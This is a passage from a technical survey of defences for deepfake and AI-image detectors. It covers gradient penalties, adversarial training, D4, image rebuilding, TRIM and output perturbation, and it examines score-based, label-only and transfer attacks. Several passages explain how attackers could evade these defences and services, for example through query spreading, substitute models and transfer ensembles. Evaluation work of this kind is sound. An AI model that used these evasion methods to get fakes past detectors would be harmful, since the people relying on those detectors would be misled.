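Some defences for deepfake detectors change how the network learns. Others clean each incoming image, or check it for signs of an attack, without changing the network. The defences' designers ran nearly all the tests themselves, and in several tests the attacker did not take the defence into account.

### Penalising steep gradients

Gandhi and Jain (2020), in *Adversarial Perturbations Fool Deepfake Detectors*, tried two defences on detectors they had trained with 5,000 photographs of celebrities and 5,000 face swaps. The simpler one, Lipschitz regularisation, adds a penalty to the training loss $J$:

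$$J_{\text{aug}} = J + \frac{\lambda}{CN}\sum_{i=1}^{C}\|\nabla_x z_i\|_2^2 .$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit for class $i$, $C$ is the number of classes, $N$ is the number of pixel values and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. A small change to the image moves a logit roughly in proportion to the logit's gradient, so an attacker should need a larger change when the gradient is small.

Defensive distillation inflated the logits until the softmax saturated. The penalty on logit gradients discourages this, because inflated logits have larger gradients. The method could still mask gradients, because it applies the penalty only at the training images, and a logit might be flat there but steep a short distance away.

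The table gives the share of fakes that a ResNet-18 detected. FGSM could change each pixel value by at most 0.02, about 5/255. The Carlini–Wagner attack has no fixed limit and searches for the smallest change that fools the network. The transfer attacks used VGG-16 as the substitute network.

| Strength $\lambda$ | No attack | FGSM, transfer | FGSM, white-box | Carlini–Wagner, transfer | Carlini–Wagner, white-box |
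|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no penalty) | 95.4% | 20.8% | 7.5% | 4.6% | 0% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 42.2% | 26.5% | 14.5% | 0% |
| 50 | 91.4% | 17.8% | 12.7% | 6.2% | 0% |
| 500 | 90.6% | 53.2% | 9.0% | 19.8% | 0% |
| 5,000 | 94.2% | 12.8% | 1.9% | 16.7% | 2.2% |

The penalty gained about ten points against each transfer attack, five against white-box FGSM and half a point against the white-box Carlini–Wagner attack, averaged over the four strengths. The gains did not grow with $\lambda$. Under transferred FGSM, two of the four strengths did worse than no penalty, so some of the differences may be variation between training runs.

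White-box attacks always succeed more often than transfer attacks of the same kind, so the results don't show that sign of gradient masking. The 2.2% in the last row is not good evidence of robustness, because the Carlini–Wagner attack has no fixed perturbation budget, and any images that it fails to fool suggest that its search missed adversarial examples that exist. Gandhi and Jain judged regularisation alone too weak for practical use.

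### When adversarial training collapses

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) report in *Adversarially Robust AI-Generated Image Detection for Free* that adversarial training, the usual benchmark for other defences, fails on detectors of AI-generated images. They trained four detectors with three versions of adversarial training. After ordinary PGD training with a perturbation budget of 8/255, CNNSpot correctly labelled 50.6% of unaltered images in a ProGAN test set and 49.9% of attacked ones. Reducing the budget to 1/255 made no difference.

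A detector that gives every image the same label would also score about 50%, so the 49.9% is not evidence of robustness, even though the undefended CNNSpot scored 0%.

Zhang and colleagues explain the collapse with mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Let $Z$ be the network's internal features for an unaltered image, $\tilde Z$ its features for the attacked version, $\Delta Z$ the difference and $Y$ the true label. They derive

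$$I(\tilde Z;Y) \approx I(Z;Y) + I(\Delta Z;Y\mid Z).$$

Adversarial training is meant to raise the left-hand side. By their account, in doing so it reduces $I(Z;Y)$, the information that the features of unaltered images carry about the label, and the features of real and fake images become entangled.

The measurements behind this account add little to the observation that training failed. Zhang and colleagues estimate $I(Z;Y)$ as the entropy of the labels minus the loss on unaltered images. With two equally common labels, the entropy is $\ln 2$, or about 0.69. A network that guesses has about the same loss, so the estimate is close to zero whatever the reason for the guessing. They estimate the last term, a conditional mutual information, by subtracting the loss on attacked images from the loss on unaltered ones. That difference is negative whenever the attack raises the loss, but conditional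 mutual information cannot be negative.

Their comparison with another task is more informative, because a ResNet-50 trained to tell dogs from cats did not collapse. One possible reason detector training collapsed is that the traces an image generator leaves are so faint that the training attack can erase or imitate them, leaving the network nothing to learn from, whereas an attacker cannot turn a dog into a cat with changes of 8/255. The optimisation may also have got stuck. Raising the attack budget gradually from zero during training would help to distinguish these explanations.

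The collapse is also less general than Zhang and colleagues suggest. In their results, the detector UnivFD was trained with TRADES, a form of adversarial training that balances ordinary accuracy against stability under attack. It kept 95.5% accuracy on unaltered ProGAN images, but PGD still reduced its accuracy to 0%.

*Towards Adversarially Robust Deepfake Detection* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2022) used two adversarially trained detectors for comparison. Both ranked unaltered images well, with average precision of 98% and 100%. One was trained with attacks on fakes only, which may have made its task easier because the attacker's changes then became a sign of a fake. Neither was robust, since the best label-only attack got 93% of fakes past one and 97% past the other.

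### Keeping attacked and original features together

Adversarial training did not collapse in an experiment on face manipulation in videos. Khan, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarially Robust Deepfake Detection via Adversarial Feature Similarity Learning*, used it as the starting point for a new loss:

$$L = L_{\text{class}} + \big(1 - \cos(f(x), f(x'))\big) + 0.1\,\cos(f(x_{\text{real}}), f(x_{\text{fake}})).$$

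$L_{\text{class}}$ is an ordinary classification loss, $f(x)$ is the network's feature vector for a video clip, and $x'$ is the same clip after a PGD attack. The cosine is 1 when two feature vectors point in the same direction. The second term therefore pulls the features of attacked and original clips together, and the third pushes those of real and fake clips apart.

The video detector RealForensics was trained on three of four kinds of face manipulation and tested on the remaining one, with each kind left out in turn. The table gives the average AUROC. The universal attack calculates one change and applies it to every video.

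| Training | No attack | PGD, ten steps | Universal attack | Transfer attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.915 | 0.011 | 0.000 | 0.368 |
| Adversarial training | 0.784 | 0.735 | 0.669 | 0.805 |
| TRADES | 0.840 | 0.767 | 0.693 | 0.824 |
| Feature similarity | 0.898 | 0.807 | 0.747 | 0.875 |

Feature similarity did best under all three attacks, and on unaltered videos its AUROC was only slightly below that of ordinary training. In a test on a separate dataset, the term that pulls attacked and original clips together raised the AUROC under PGD from 0.01 to 0.81, and the third term added about 0.02.

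The construction does not force the gradient to disappear, but training against a weak attack can cause a network to mask its gradients, as it did with Papernot and colleagues' digit classifier. Khan and colleagues trained with only five PGD steps. Another warning sign is that the universal attack lowered the AUROC further than PGD did for all three of their defended detectors. PGD adapts to each video and could have used the same universal change, so if both attacks had the same budget, PGD should have done at least as well. The AUROC of 0.807 is therefore probably at least 0.06 too high.

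Khan and colleagues gave the attacker the defended network's weights, but they ran PGD for at most ten steps and report no result with AutoAttack. PGD may have needed more steps to succeed. Hooda and colleagues adversarially trained an image detector with ten-step PGD and found that 100-step PGD evaded it completely.

### Splitting the image by frequency

Hooda and colleagues propose D4, a defence that divides the frequencies in each image among four networks, with no frequency given to more than one. A discrete cosine transform obtains these frequencies by expressing the image as a sum of wave patterns, from broad gradations to fine texture. Each network is adversarially trained, and D4 combines their votes. The researchers expect each network to work with its share because generators leave traces across much of the spectrum.

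Since the wave patterns are perpendicular to each other, so are the gradients of networks that see different ones. Hooda and colleagues use this to limit the number of ways to attack the ensemble. Suppose fooling network $j$ requires raising its loss by $\gamma_j$, and its loss has gradient $g_j$. If the losses are roughly linear near the image, the number of perpendicular changes of length $\epsilon$ that each fool all $n$ networks is at most

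$$k = \frac{\epsilon^2\sum_j \|g_j\|^2}{\big(\sum_j \gamma_j\big)^2}.$$

For $n$ similar networks, this is $1/n$ of the limit for one of them.

An attacker needs only one such change, so $k$ can be set to 1. The shortest change that fools four similar networks is then twice as long as the shortest that fools one. However, a simple calculation that is not in the paper suggests that splitting the frequencies does not provide this advantage. Adding the four networks' outputs would produce a single detector with four times the margin and a gradient twice as long, so fooling it would also take a change twice as long. The benefit must then come from making the detector use the whole spectrum evenly instead of relying on a few fragile frequencies. This is close to the designers' suggestion that splitting makes each network learn more from robust traces.

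Hooda and colleagues tested D4 with six label-only attacks, each with 50,000 queries per image. The fakes were bedroom scenes from a diffusion model. The attacks could change an image by an L2 norm of up to 10, which is about 6.6 brightness levels per pixel value if spread evenly. Hooda and colleagues also tested three earlier defences for deepfake detectors, all of which combine several networks that see the whole image.

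| Detector | Average precision, no attack | Highest success rate of the six attacks |
|---|---|---|
| EnsembleDet | 100% | 100% |
| ARDD | 100% | 100% |
| ARDD with adversarial training | 100% | 97% |
| One adversarially trained network using all frequencies | 98% | 93% |
| D4 with four networks | 93% | 28% |

Masked gradients in the usual sense cannot explain D4's result, because label-only attacks do not use the model's gradient. The six attacks succeeded on 28%, 8%, 8%, 3%, 2% and 0% of images. An attacker who tried all six would succeed on between 28% and 49%, depending on how many images were vulnerable to more than one attack, so the 28% may still understate the risk.

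The detector's threshold could also have helped it resist the attacks, since attack success depends on the threshold, unlike average precision. On fakes from one of the other diffusion models, all six attacks failed on every image. A false-positive rate at the same threshold would show how much of this was due to robustness rather than the threshold.

White-box attacks are the harder test, and nothing in D4 obviously prevents them, since backpropagation can run through a cosine transform. An earlier version of the paper attacked a randomised form of the ensemble with 500 PGD steps. It reports robust accuracy of up to about 70%, compared with 0% for a single adversarially trained network, but perturbations were limited to only 1/255.

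In a white-box test on CIFAR-10 that included larger perturbation budgets, the four-network ensemble kept 59.8% accuracy at 1/255, 1.2% at 4/255 and 0% at 8/255. Hooda and colleagues suspect that ordinary photographs lack the repeated evidence across frequencies that fakes contain. This is plausible, but only white-box tests on deepfakes with larger budgets would confirm it.

### Rebuilding the image

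Gandhi and Jain's second defence uses Deep Image Prior, a method for repairing damaged pictures. It takes an untrained image-generating network $f$, gives it a fixed random input $s$, and adjusts its weights $\theta$ until it reproduces the one image in question:

$$\min_\theta \|f(\theta, s) - x'\|^2 .$$

Networks of this type reproduce natural shapes before they reproduce fine noise. If the process stops early enough, the output should resemble the picture without the attacker's changes. Gandhi and Jain stopped after 6,000 steps and passed the result to a ResNet. They had trained the ResNet further on partly blurred images because the rebuilt pictures were slightly blurred.

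They tested 100 images:

- 40 attacked fakes that had fooled the classifier
- 40 attacked fakes that it had caught anyway
- 10 unaltered fakes
- 10 real photographs

The defence corrected 38 of the 40 successful attacks (95%) and labelled 59 of the other 60 images correctly (98%). For these results, the threshold for labelling an image real was lowered from the usual 50% probability to 25%. At 50%, the defence caught every fake but labelled three of the ten real photographs fake.

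Ten photographs are too few to estimate a false-positive rate. With nine of ten classified correctly, the 95% confidence interval for the true accuracy runs from about 55% to 99.7%. The stopping point is also open to doubt, because Gandhi and Jain chose it after comparing results between 2,500 and 7,500 steps. In one plotted example, the output for an attacked fake starts moving towards "real" after about 5,000 steps, only 1,000 before the chosen stopping point. An attack whose changes appeared slightly earlier in the rebuilding might succeed.

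The defence is also a typical source of unusable gradients. A white-box attacker would have to backpropagate through 6,000 weight updates to get the exact gradient, which could make it vanish or explode, as in PixelDefend. The attacks in the experiment targeted the classifier without the rebuilding step, and the paper reports no adaptive test. The 95% therefore measures protection against an attacker who does not know about the defence.

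BPDA is an obvious technique to try, though it did poorly against DiffPure, which also removes much of the attacker's change. A shortened rebuilding process might provide better gradients, as a shortened purifier did for Lee and Kim. Either test would take a lot of computation. Rebuilding one image took about 30 minutes on the graphics processor that Gandhi and Jain used. At that speed, a 100-step attack would take about 50 hours per image.

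### Reversing suspicious labels

Zhang and colleagues proposed TRIM as an alternative to adversarial training. It leaves the detector's weights unchanged and looks for signs that an attack has succeeded, beginning with the entropy of the two output probabilities:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i .$$

The entropy is close to zero when the detector is very confident and highest when both labels are equally likely. In the designers' tests, successful white-box attacks tended to make the detector extremely confident, while score-based attacks left the image close to the decision boundary. TRIM therefore reverses the label if the entropy is outside a chosen range.

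TRIM runs a second check on images inside the range. It usually blurs, randomly crops and mirrors each image, then compares the detector's output before and after. If the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two outputs is too large, TRIM reverses the label. The reasoning is that these operations disrupt an attacker's changes more than they disrupt the picture.

TRIM's accuracy, averaged over six attacks and four detectors, was 91.97% on ProGAN and 83.96% on GenImage, a dataset with fakes from several generators. The best earlier defences averaged 58.09% and 55.05%, not much better than always giving the same label.

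In some tests, detectors using TRIM were more accurate on attacked images than on unaltered ones. On GenImage, CNNSpot with TRIM correctly labelled 89.6% of unaltered images and 100% of images attacked with PGD.

The entropy range explains how this can happen. For CNNSpot it runs from $10^{-15}$ to 0.1, which works out to logits with absolute values between about 4 and 38. An attack that lowers a fake's logit to −20 passes the entropy check, but one that continues to −50 triggers a reversal, and TRIM labels the image fake again. PGD keeps increasing the loss until it runs out of steps, so it can reach an image that fools the detector and still return a later one that doesn't. Pintor and colleagues' indicator for discarded successes is meant to detect a similar fault.

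The same rule can turn a correct label into a wrong one. For example, TRIM would label a fake image as real if the unmodified CNNSpot gave it a logit of 50.

Zhang and colleagues tried two attacks meant to avoid the entropy check: PGD with a budget of 1/255, and a version of the Carlini–Wagner attack that stops near the decision boundary. With the entropy check alone, CNNSpot's accuracy on ProGAN fell to 34.8% under the first and 4.0% under the second. With both checks, accuracy was 92.1% and 90.8%. The lowest result for the complete defence was just under 58%, for UnivFD on GenImage.

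These attacks were adapted only to the first check. The paper does not report an attack that also tried to keep the output steady after blurring, cropping and mirroring. Those operations all have usable derivatives, and an attacker could use EOT to average over the random crops. For two of the four detectors, the second check only mirrors the image, so it involves no randomness.

Such an attack could work. Tramèr and colleagues completely evaded a similar check, based on random noise, by optimising their images to behave like ordinary ones.

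### Measuring the shift from a median filter

Kim and colleagues tested a simpler check of the same kind. It applies a median filter, which replaces each pixel value with the median of the 3-by-3 block around it and so removes much of the finest detail. The score is how much the filter shifts the detector's logit, $|f(T(x)) - f(x)|$, where $f$ is the logit, $x$ is the image and $T$ is the filter. A large shift suggests an attack, but the score does not show whether the image is real or fake.

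They compared six detectors that all use the same CLIP vision model but adapt it to deepfake detection in different ways. Only one, EFFORT, separated attacked from clean images fairly well for images from every source. Its AUROC was 0.98 for the faces the team had submitted to ImageCLEF, 0.89 for both face swaps and faces with altered expressions, and 0.81 for other AI-generated images. EFFORT was one of the 12 detectors the team had targeted when attacking the submitted faces, which may partly explain the 0.98.

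In Kim and colleagues' tests, training only a final layer gave a stronger signal than retraining the whole CLIP model, but updating about 1% of the weights gave the weakest signal of the three. This did not fit their expectation that the signal would be strongest in detectors whose training changed CLIP least. They have no tested explanation for EFFORT's advantage.

In a pilot test on the detector with only a final layer trained, the filter shifted the logit by an average of 31 for attacked images and 0.85 for real ones. The researchers nearly missed this difference because they first converted the outputs to probabilities and back. The probabilities were saturated, so rounding reduced the 31 to 0.30, and the attacked images appeared to shift less than the real ones.

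JPEG compression weakens the signal because it also removes fine detail. At JPEG quality 80, EFFORT's AUROC for face swaps fell from 0.89 to 0.68. At quality 70 it was 0.47, no better than chance, and none of the filter combinations tested recovered a usable signal at quality 70 or below. An attacker could compress an image before posting it, and many platforms compress images anyway. Heavy compression might also disable the attack, so the weaker signal matters most for attacks that survive compression.

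A check with a good AUROC can still raise many false alarms if attacks are rare. If one upload in a thousand contains an attack, and the check catches 80% of these while flagging 5% of other images, only about 1.6% of the flagged images would contain an attack.

The filter leaves the detector's own gradient unchanged, so masking is unlikely to explain the results. None of the attacks was designed to limit the shift, which is the larger gap in the tests. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that an image designed with EFFORT in mind could plausibly evade both the detector and the check. Feature squeezing, an older method that also compares a detector's outputs before and after simplifying the image, performed very differently depending on the attack. In Zhang and colleagues' tests on CNNSpot and ProGAN, it had 98% accuracy under PGD but 4% under the Carlini–Wagner attack.

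### What a guarantee would require

None of these defences guarantees that a detector will resist every change of a given size. Randomised smoothing can provide such a guarantee. The operator adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to many copies of the image and returns the most common label. If at least a share $p$ of all possible noisy copies would get that label, no change shorter than

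$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can alter the result, even if the attacker knows the weights and the method. Because the operator has to estimate $p$ from a sample, the guarantee carries a small chance of error.

Carlini and Farid found that changes of length 0.1 got nearly all fakes past CNNSpot. According to the formula with $p = 0.99$, a detector would have to tolerate noise with a $\sigma$ of about 0.043, or 11 brightness levels, to rule out such changes. Ruling out every change within the usual 8/255 budget would require a $\sigma$ of about 5, several times the whole brightness range, because these changes can reach a length of about 12 on a 224-by-224 image.

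This method therefore cannot provide the larger guarantee. Even the smaller one could be difficult to achieve, because noise can cover the faint traces that detectors rely on. D4's average precision fell from 93% to 78% when Hooda and colleagues added noise with a standard deviation of 2, apparently measured in brightness levels. Training on noisy images would probably help, but experiments are needed to measure by how much.

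### How thoroughly each defence was tested

| Defence | Mechanism | Risk of masked gradients | Test by an attacker who knew the defence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz regularisation | Penalises large logit gradients in training | Moderate | White-box FGSM and Carlini–Wagner | Caught at most 26.5% and 2.2% of attacked fakes |
| Adversarial training of AI-image detectors | Trains on attacked images | Moderate if the training attack is weak | White-box attacks | Accuracy often near 50%, even without an attack |
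| Feature similarity | Pulls attacked and original features together | Moderate, with one warning sign | White-box attacks, with PGD limited to ten steps | AUROC 0.81 under PGD, 0.75 under a universal attack |
| D4 | Gives each network different frequencies | Low | White-box PGD at 1/255 on an earlier, randomised version | Up to about 70% robust accuracy; in later label-only tests, attacks succeeded on at most 28% in the main comparison |
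| Deep Image Prior | Rebuilds the image before classifying it | High | None reported | Corrected 38 of 40 successful attacks |
| TRIM | Reverses the label when the output looks suspicious | Moderate, because ordinary attacks can overshoot | Partial: two attacks aimed at the first check only | 58% to 99% accuracy under those attacks |
| Median-filter check | Flags images whose logit shifts after filtering | Low | None reported | AUROC 0.81 to 0.98 with EFFORT; no usable signal at JPEG quality 70 |

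## Output perturbation on a deepfake detection service

A deepfake detection service might be a website that accepts images and returns the probability that each one is fake. The operator keeps the detector's weights secret, so an attacker can learn about the detector only from its answers. Output perturbation is meant for this situation, but no tests of it on a deepfake detector appear to have been published. Researchers have tested it on general image classifiers, as Fu and colleagues did with ImageNet. The case for using it on a detection service therefore rests on the defences' formulas and on what attacks have done to undefended detectors.

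### Why two classes are a hard case

Suppose the service labels an image fake when the probability is above 50%. For an image it labels fake, the margin $m$ and the reported probability $p$ then determine each other:

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-m}}, \qquad m = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

A rule that falsifies the margin therefore also falsifies the probability. The table shows the effect of AAA-linear, which reflects each margin about the middle of an interval of length 6. These figures, like the other two-class calculations below, come from the published formulas, not from an experiment.

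| True margin | True probability of "fake" | Shown margin | Shown probability of "fake" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62.2% | 5.5 | 99.6% |
| 1 | 73.1% | 5 | 99.3% |
| 3 | 95.3% | 3 | 95.3% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 1 | 73.1% |
| 5.9 | 99.7% | 0.1 | 52.5% |

Within the interval, the images that the detector classifies with the least confidence get the highest scores. Dashed Line Defense is more erratic. Two images with true margins of 5 and 4.9 both have an unperturbed score of 99.3% likely to be fake. With the defence's published settings, the first would get 57.4% and the second 99.5%.

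With more than two classes, a defence has some freedom to vary the top probability while showing the same margin. With ten classes, a shown margin of 1 allows any top probability from 23.2% to 73.1%, whereas with two classes the top probability must be 73.1%.

Chen and colleagues designed AAA to mislead attackers while keeping the confidence accurate, but it can't do both with two classes. AAA minimises the error in the false margin plus $\beta$ times the error in the confidence. Moving the margin by 1 changes a two-class probability by at most 0.25. If $\beta$ is below 4, correcting the confidence always increases this sum, so the service returns the false margin unchanged. If $\beta$ is very large, the service returns a nearly accurate confidence, but this rises and falls with the true margin, so Square Attack can use it to guide its search.

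The same conflict arises with any fixed rule that depends only on the logit. If the reported probability always rises with the logit, every comparison between two images has the same result as without the defence, so a random search works as before. Otherwise, the service gives some pairs of images the same score or ranks them in the wrong order, and honest users see the same errors as attackers.

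Gradient Confusion Defense also uses the model's gradient, but this doesn't help with two classes. Let $f$ be the gap between the two highest true probabilities, $\tilde f$ the gap between the returned ones, and $\tilde p$ the returned probability of the top class. The defence's assumption that the true and returned logits change with the image in the same way then gives

$$\nabla f = 2p(1-p)\,\nabla m, \qquad \nabla \tilde f = 2\tilde p(1-\tilde p)\,\nabla m .$$

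Both gradients are positive multiples of $\nabla m$, so they point in the same direction. The defence can at most shrink the second gradient by reporting more confidence than the detector has. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* doesn't discuss this case.

### Random noise on a confident score

Random noise harms honest users much less than a false margin does. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 typically moves a score of 90% by about one percentage point.

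Output noise hinders an attacker more when the detector is confident. Lowering a fake's logit from 10 to 9 changes the probability by 0.00008. To detect that change through noise of 0.01 with 95% certainty, an attacker who averages repeated queries would have to query each image about 89,000 times. Lowering the logit from 1 to 0 changes the probability by 0.23, which an attacker can detect with a single comparison.

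The noise therefore protects best at the start of an attack, when the detector is still confident. An attacker can get past this stage with a larger step. Lowering the logit from 10 to 3 reduces the probability by 0.047, so a single noisy comparison ranks the two outputs correctly more than 99.9% of the time. Such steps are plausible, since Carlini and Farid found that tiny changes were enough to fool CNNSpot.

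Rounding has a similar effect without any noise. A service that reports whole percentages shows 100% for every logit above about 5.3, so small changes to an image that the detector very confidently classifies as fake don't change the reported score. This is the score-based equivalent of a saturated gradient, and an attacker can also overcome it with a large enough step.

### What honest users lose

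AAA keeps every label the same only at the operator's own threshold, and customers often choose a different one. Mavali, Ricker and colleagues (2024) report in *Adversarial Robustness of AI-Generated Image Detectors in the Real World* that HIVE, a commercial detection service, suggests a threshold of 0.9 for its scores.

Suppose a newsroom using that threshold relied on a service protected by AAA-linear. Images with a true probability between 50% and 90% would get scores between 97.8% and 99.8%, so the newsroom would treat them all as fake. Images with a true probability between 97.8% and 99.8% would get scores between 50% and 90%, so it would let them through. The rule preserves labels only at thresholds on the edge of an interval, such as 50% or 99.75%.

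Other users treat the score as evidence. A margin of 5 corresponds to odds of 148 to 1 that the image is fake, and a margin of 1 to odds of 2.7 to 1. A fact-checker who combined the score with other evidence would give the detector's result far too little weight if the service showed 1 when the true margin was 5, and far too much in the reverse case.

Many detectors are poorly calibrated, so even an undistorted score can be misleading. A customer can correct for this by running the detector on images of known origin and checking how often each score is right. To correct a reflected score, however, the customer would need to know the reflection rule, and publishing the rule would also give it to attackers.

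### Estimating gradients from a video detector's scores

In 2020, *Adversarial Deepfakes* tested a score-based attack on deepfake detectors. The attack received only the probabilities of "real" and "fake" for each video frame. It estimated the gradient with NES, which compares the scores of randomly altered copies of the frame, and then changed the frame in small steps within a limit of 16/255. The attacker also knew how the detector found and cropped faces.

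The tests used fake videos from four face-manipulation methods. XceptionNet and MesoNet classified each frame separately, while a third detector classified seven frames at a time and was tested on a different set of videos. A second version of the attack averaged over blurring, noise, shifts and rescaling so that the changes would remain effective after compression. The table gives the share of fake frames, or of seven-frame sequences, that each detector classified as real.

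| Detector | Basic attack, uncompressed video | Basic attack, compressed video | Robust attack, uncompressed video | Robust attack, compressed video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XceptionNet | 94.7% | 63.7% | 96.2% | 83.9% |
| MesoNet | 85.9% | 78.2% | 86.4% | 78.3% |
| Seven-frame detector | 88.0% | 24.4% | 88.2% | 51.0% |

(The paper's text gives slightly higher rates than its table for the basic attack on XceptionNet and MesoNet.)

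Against the frame-by-frame detectors, the basic attack took an average of 985 queries per frame and the robust attack took 2,153. A ten-second video at 30 frames a second has 300 frames, so the basic attack would need about 295,000 queries. A still image needs only as many queries as one frame, so a query limit that stops an attack on a video may not stop one on a photograph.

Output perturbation could have hindered this attack. Aithal and Li's noise stopped NES almost completely on ImageNet. AAA-linear would have reversed the sign of the estimated slope inside each interval, so the attack would have made the frames look more fake to the detector.

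An attacker who knew about AAA-linear could undo it by reflecting the margin again. This is easier with two classes, because the recovered margin is then exact apart from rounding when $\beta$ is below 4, whereas with many classes it is only approximate.

A strict query limit may provide much of the same protection. Mavali and colleagues gave a similar slope-estimating attack at most 500 queries per image and used 50 samples for each gradient estimate, which allowed at most ten steps. With a budget of 8/255, the attack lowered the average AUROC of four image detectors from 0.875 to 0.738, though one detector's AUROC rose slightly. This is weak evidence about score-based attacks in general, because they did not test Square Attack, which usually needs far fewer queries than slope estimation.

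### Attacks that need only the label

A label-only attack uses only the detector's label, so a defence that changes the scores but not the label has no effect on it. The attack usually starts from an image that the detector labels "real", such as a heavily distorted copy of the fake, and brings it closer to the original fake while keeping that label.

The attacker first finds where the label flips between the original and the distorted copy by repeatedly halving the interval that contains the flip. If the two images differ by 100 brightness levels per pixel value, seven queries locate the flip to within one level.

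At that point, small random changes push the image to one side of the boundary or the other. The attacker submits copies altered in this way, adds the changes that produced "real", subtracts those that produced "fake", and averages the result. The average points roughly toward the "real" side. A step in that direction gives the attacker room to move the image closer to the original again. The attacker repeats these steps until the remaining change fits within the budget.

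A label carries less information than a score, but the difference can be small at the decision boundary. If the boundary is nearly flat and the image has many more pixel values than the attacker has queries, estimating the boundary's direction from labels takes about 1.6 times ($\pi/2$) as many queries as estimating it from exact scores. Most of the extra queries in a label-only attack come from starting far from the original image and having to return to the boundary after every step. Square Attack avoids these queries because it stays within the perturbation budget from the start.

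In practice, label-only attacks need thousands of queries, while score-based attacks need as few as dozens, according to Chen and colleagues. With 50,000 queries per image, Hooda and colleagues' best label-only attack got nearly all fakes past every detector they compared except their own D4. That query allowance was generous, but the result shows that secret weights and hidden scores are not enough on their own to protect a detector.

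### Returning only a label

Neekhara, Dolhansky and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Threats to DeepFake Detection*, argue that an operator can easily stop the score-based attack on video detectors by withholding raw scores and limiting queries. Withholding scores does stop that attack, which can't run without them, but it doesn't stop attacks that need only the detector's label.

Returning only a label gives an attacker less information than changing the score by a fixed rule that the attacker can undo. The outputs of AAA-linear and Dashed Line Defense contain enough information to recover the true margin, whereas a label reveals only which side of the threshold the image is on. Returning only a label also avoids giving honest users a false score.

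However, users can no longer choose their own threshold or tell a borderline result from a confident one. Broad bands such as "probably real", "uncertain" and "probably fake" would restore some of this information. They would also help an attacker, because each band has its own boundary and reaching "uncertain" shows that the search is making progress.

An operator could give accurate scores to customers it has vetted and only labels to everyone else. Fewer people could then run a score-based attack, though an attacker might still pose as a customer or use a customer's account.

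### Detecting suspicious sequences of queries

A query-based attack has to submit many similar images. With a budget of 8/255, any two images that Square Attack submits for the same fake differ by at most 16/255 in any pixel value. The operator can store a compact fingerprint of each upload and, when too many fingerprints match, block the account or send it misleading answers. Unlike output perturbation, this does not change the scores ordinary users receive, and it can also catch label-only attacks.

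It is hard to decide how similar two submissions must be before the service flags them. When a picture spreads online, many people may submit copies that differ only in compression or size. Neighbouring frames of a video are often almost identical, so a service that checks frames one at a time would constantly flag honest uploads. Requiring a closer match would flag fewer of these but also make the check easier for attackers to evade.

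An attacker who knows about the check might try to avoid it by cropping or mirroring each query to change its fingerprint, provided the detector's output still reveals something about the original image. They could also spread the queries over time or, as Papernot and colleagues noted, over several accounts.

Sequence detection also works poorly against attackers who train a substitute model, because their queries don't have to resemble each other. If each query cost one cent, the 800 queries that Papernot and colleagues used for a digit classifier would cost \$8, and the resulting substitute could be used to attack any number of images. A 50,000-query attack would cost \$500 for a single image. A useful substitute for a deepfake detector would probably take more queries to train, but many attackers don't need to train one because good detectors are publicly available.

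### Attacks that never query the service

An attacker can develop a transfer attack on published detectors and submit nothing to the service until the fake is finished. Perturbed scores, bare labels, query limits and sequence detection don't affect this attack, because they all depend on the attacker querying the service while making the fake. In *Exposing Vulnerabilities of Deepfake Detection Systems with Robust Attacks*, Hussain, Neekhara and colleagues (2021) consider transfer the more practical threat because a service can hide its model and limit queries.

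Neekhara and colleagues measured how well attacks transferred between four networks from the three winning entries in Facebook's DeepFake Detection Challenge. They altered 100 fake and 100 real videos with a perturbation budget of 16/255 and counted an attack as successful if it reversed a correct label.

With an ordinary gradient attack, the success rate on networks other than the substitute averaged 38% and ranged from 12% to 94%. The detectors find, crop and resize faces differently, which disrupts a precisely calculated change to the image. Averaging the attack over random shifts, rescaling and noise raised the average success rate to 61%, with a range of 33.5% to 99%.

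The success rate depended heavily on the choice of substitute. Changes calculated on one of the networks fooled each of the other three at least 72% of the time, while changes calculated on another succeeded at most 49% of the time. An attacker who cannot check the result would not know which substitute works best. They could attack several at once, and more recent studies show how much this helps.

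*RAID* attacked seven detectors of AI-generated images together, averaging their losses. To test transfer, it left out one detector at a time and attacked it with changes calculated on the other six. At a budget of 16/255, the AUROC of the omitted detector fell to between 0.02 and 0.36. Attacks on a single CLIP-based detector had hardly affected CNNSpot or Corvi, a modified version of CNNSpot, and both detectors kept an AUROC of at least 0.93. The combined attack reduced CNNSpot's AUROC to 0.26 and Corvi's to 0.13.

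Random noise with the same limit reduced the AUROC by an average of 10% to 16% across the three budgets, compared with 65% to 87% for the combined attack. Sensitivity to noise therefore explains only a small part of the result.

The full benchmark contains 216,000 altered images, made by applying three attacks, each at three budgets, to 24,000 originals. The researchers also tested five detectors trained by other groups on part of the benchmark.

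| Detector | AUROC, no attack | Budget of 8/255 | Budget of 16/255 | Budget of 32/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Effort | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| DDD | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| OmniAID | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| DDA | 0.93 | 0.52 | 0.34 | 0.16 |

The transferred attacks worked much better on some detectors than on others. OmniAID and DDA ranked most attacked fakes below attacked real images at 16/255, while the other three detectors stayed somewhat better than chance. The researchers don't call changes of 16/255 or more imperceptible, and they warn that a detector that does well on the benchmark may still fail against an attack designed for it.

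### Compression and a commercial detector

Platforms usually compress and resize uploads, which might destroy an attacker's changes. Mavali and colleagues tested this on 1,500 images, half of them real, with a perturbation budget of 8/255. For their strongest attack, they calculated the changes using three detectors, randomly resizing or otherwise transforming the image at each step, and then tested the altered images on a fourth detector.

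Without compression, the attack lowered the four detectors' average AUROC from 0.875 to 0.00 in the paper's main table, or to 0.02 in its results for each dataset. The two sets of results differ more after processing. When the researchers shrank the images to 75% of their size and compressed them at JPEG quality 50, the AUROC was 0.015 in the main table and 0.087 in the results for each dataset. After much heavier processing, it was 0.28 and 0.44 respectively, compared with 0.67 for processed images without an attack. Ordinary compression therefore did little to help the detectors. The heaviest processing weakened the attack but also worsened the detectors' performance on unattacked images.

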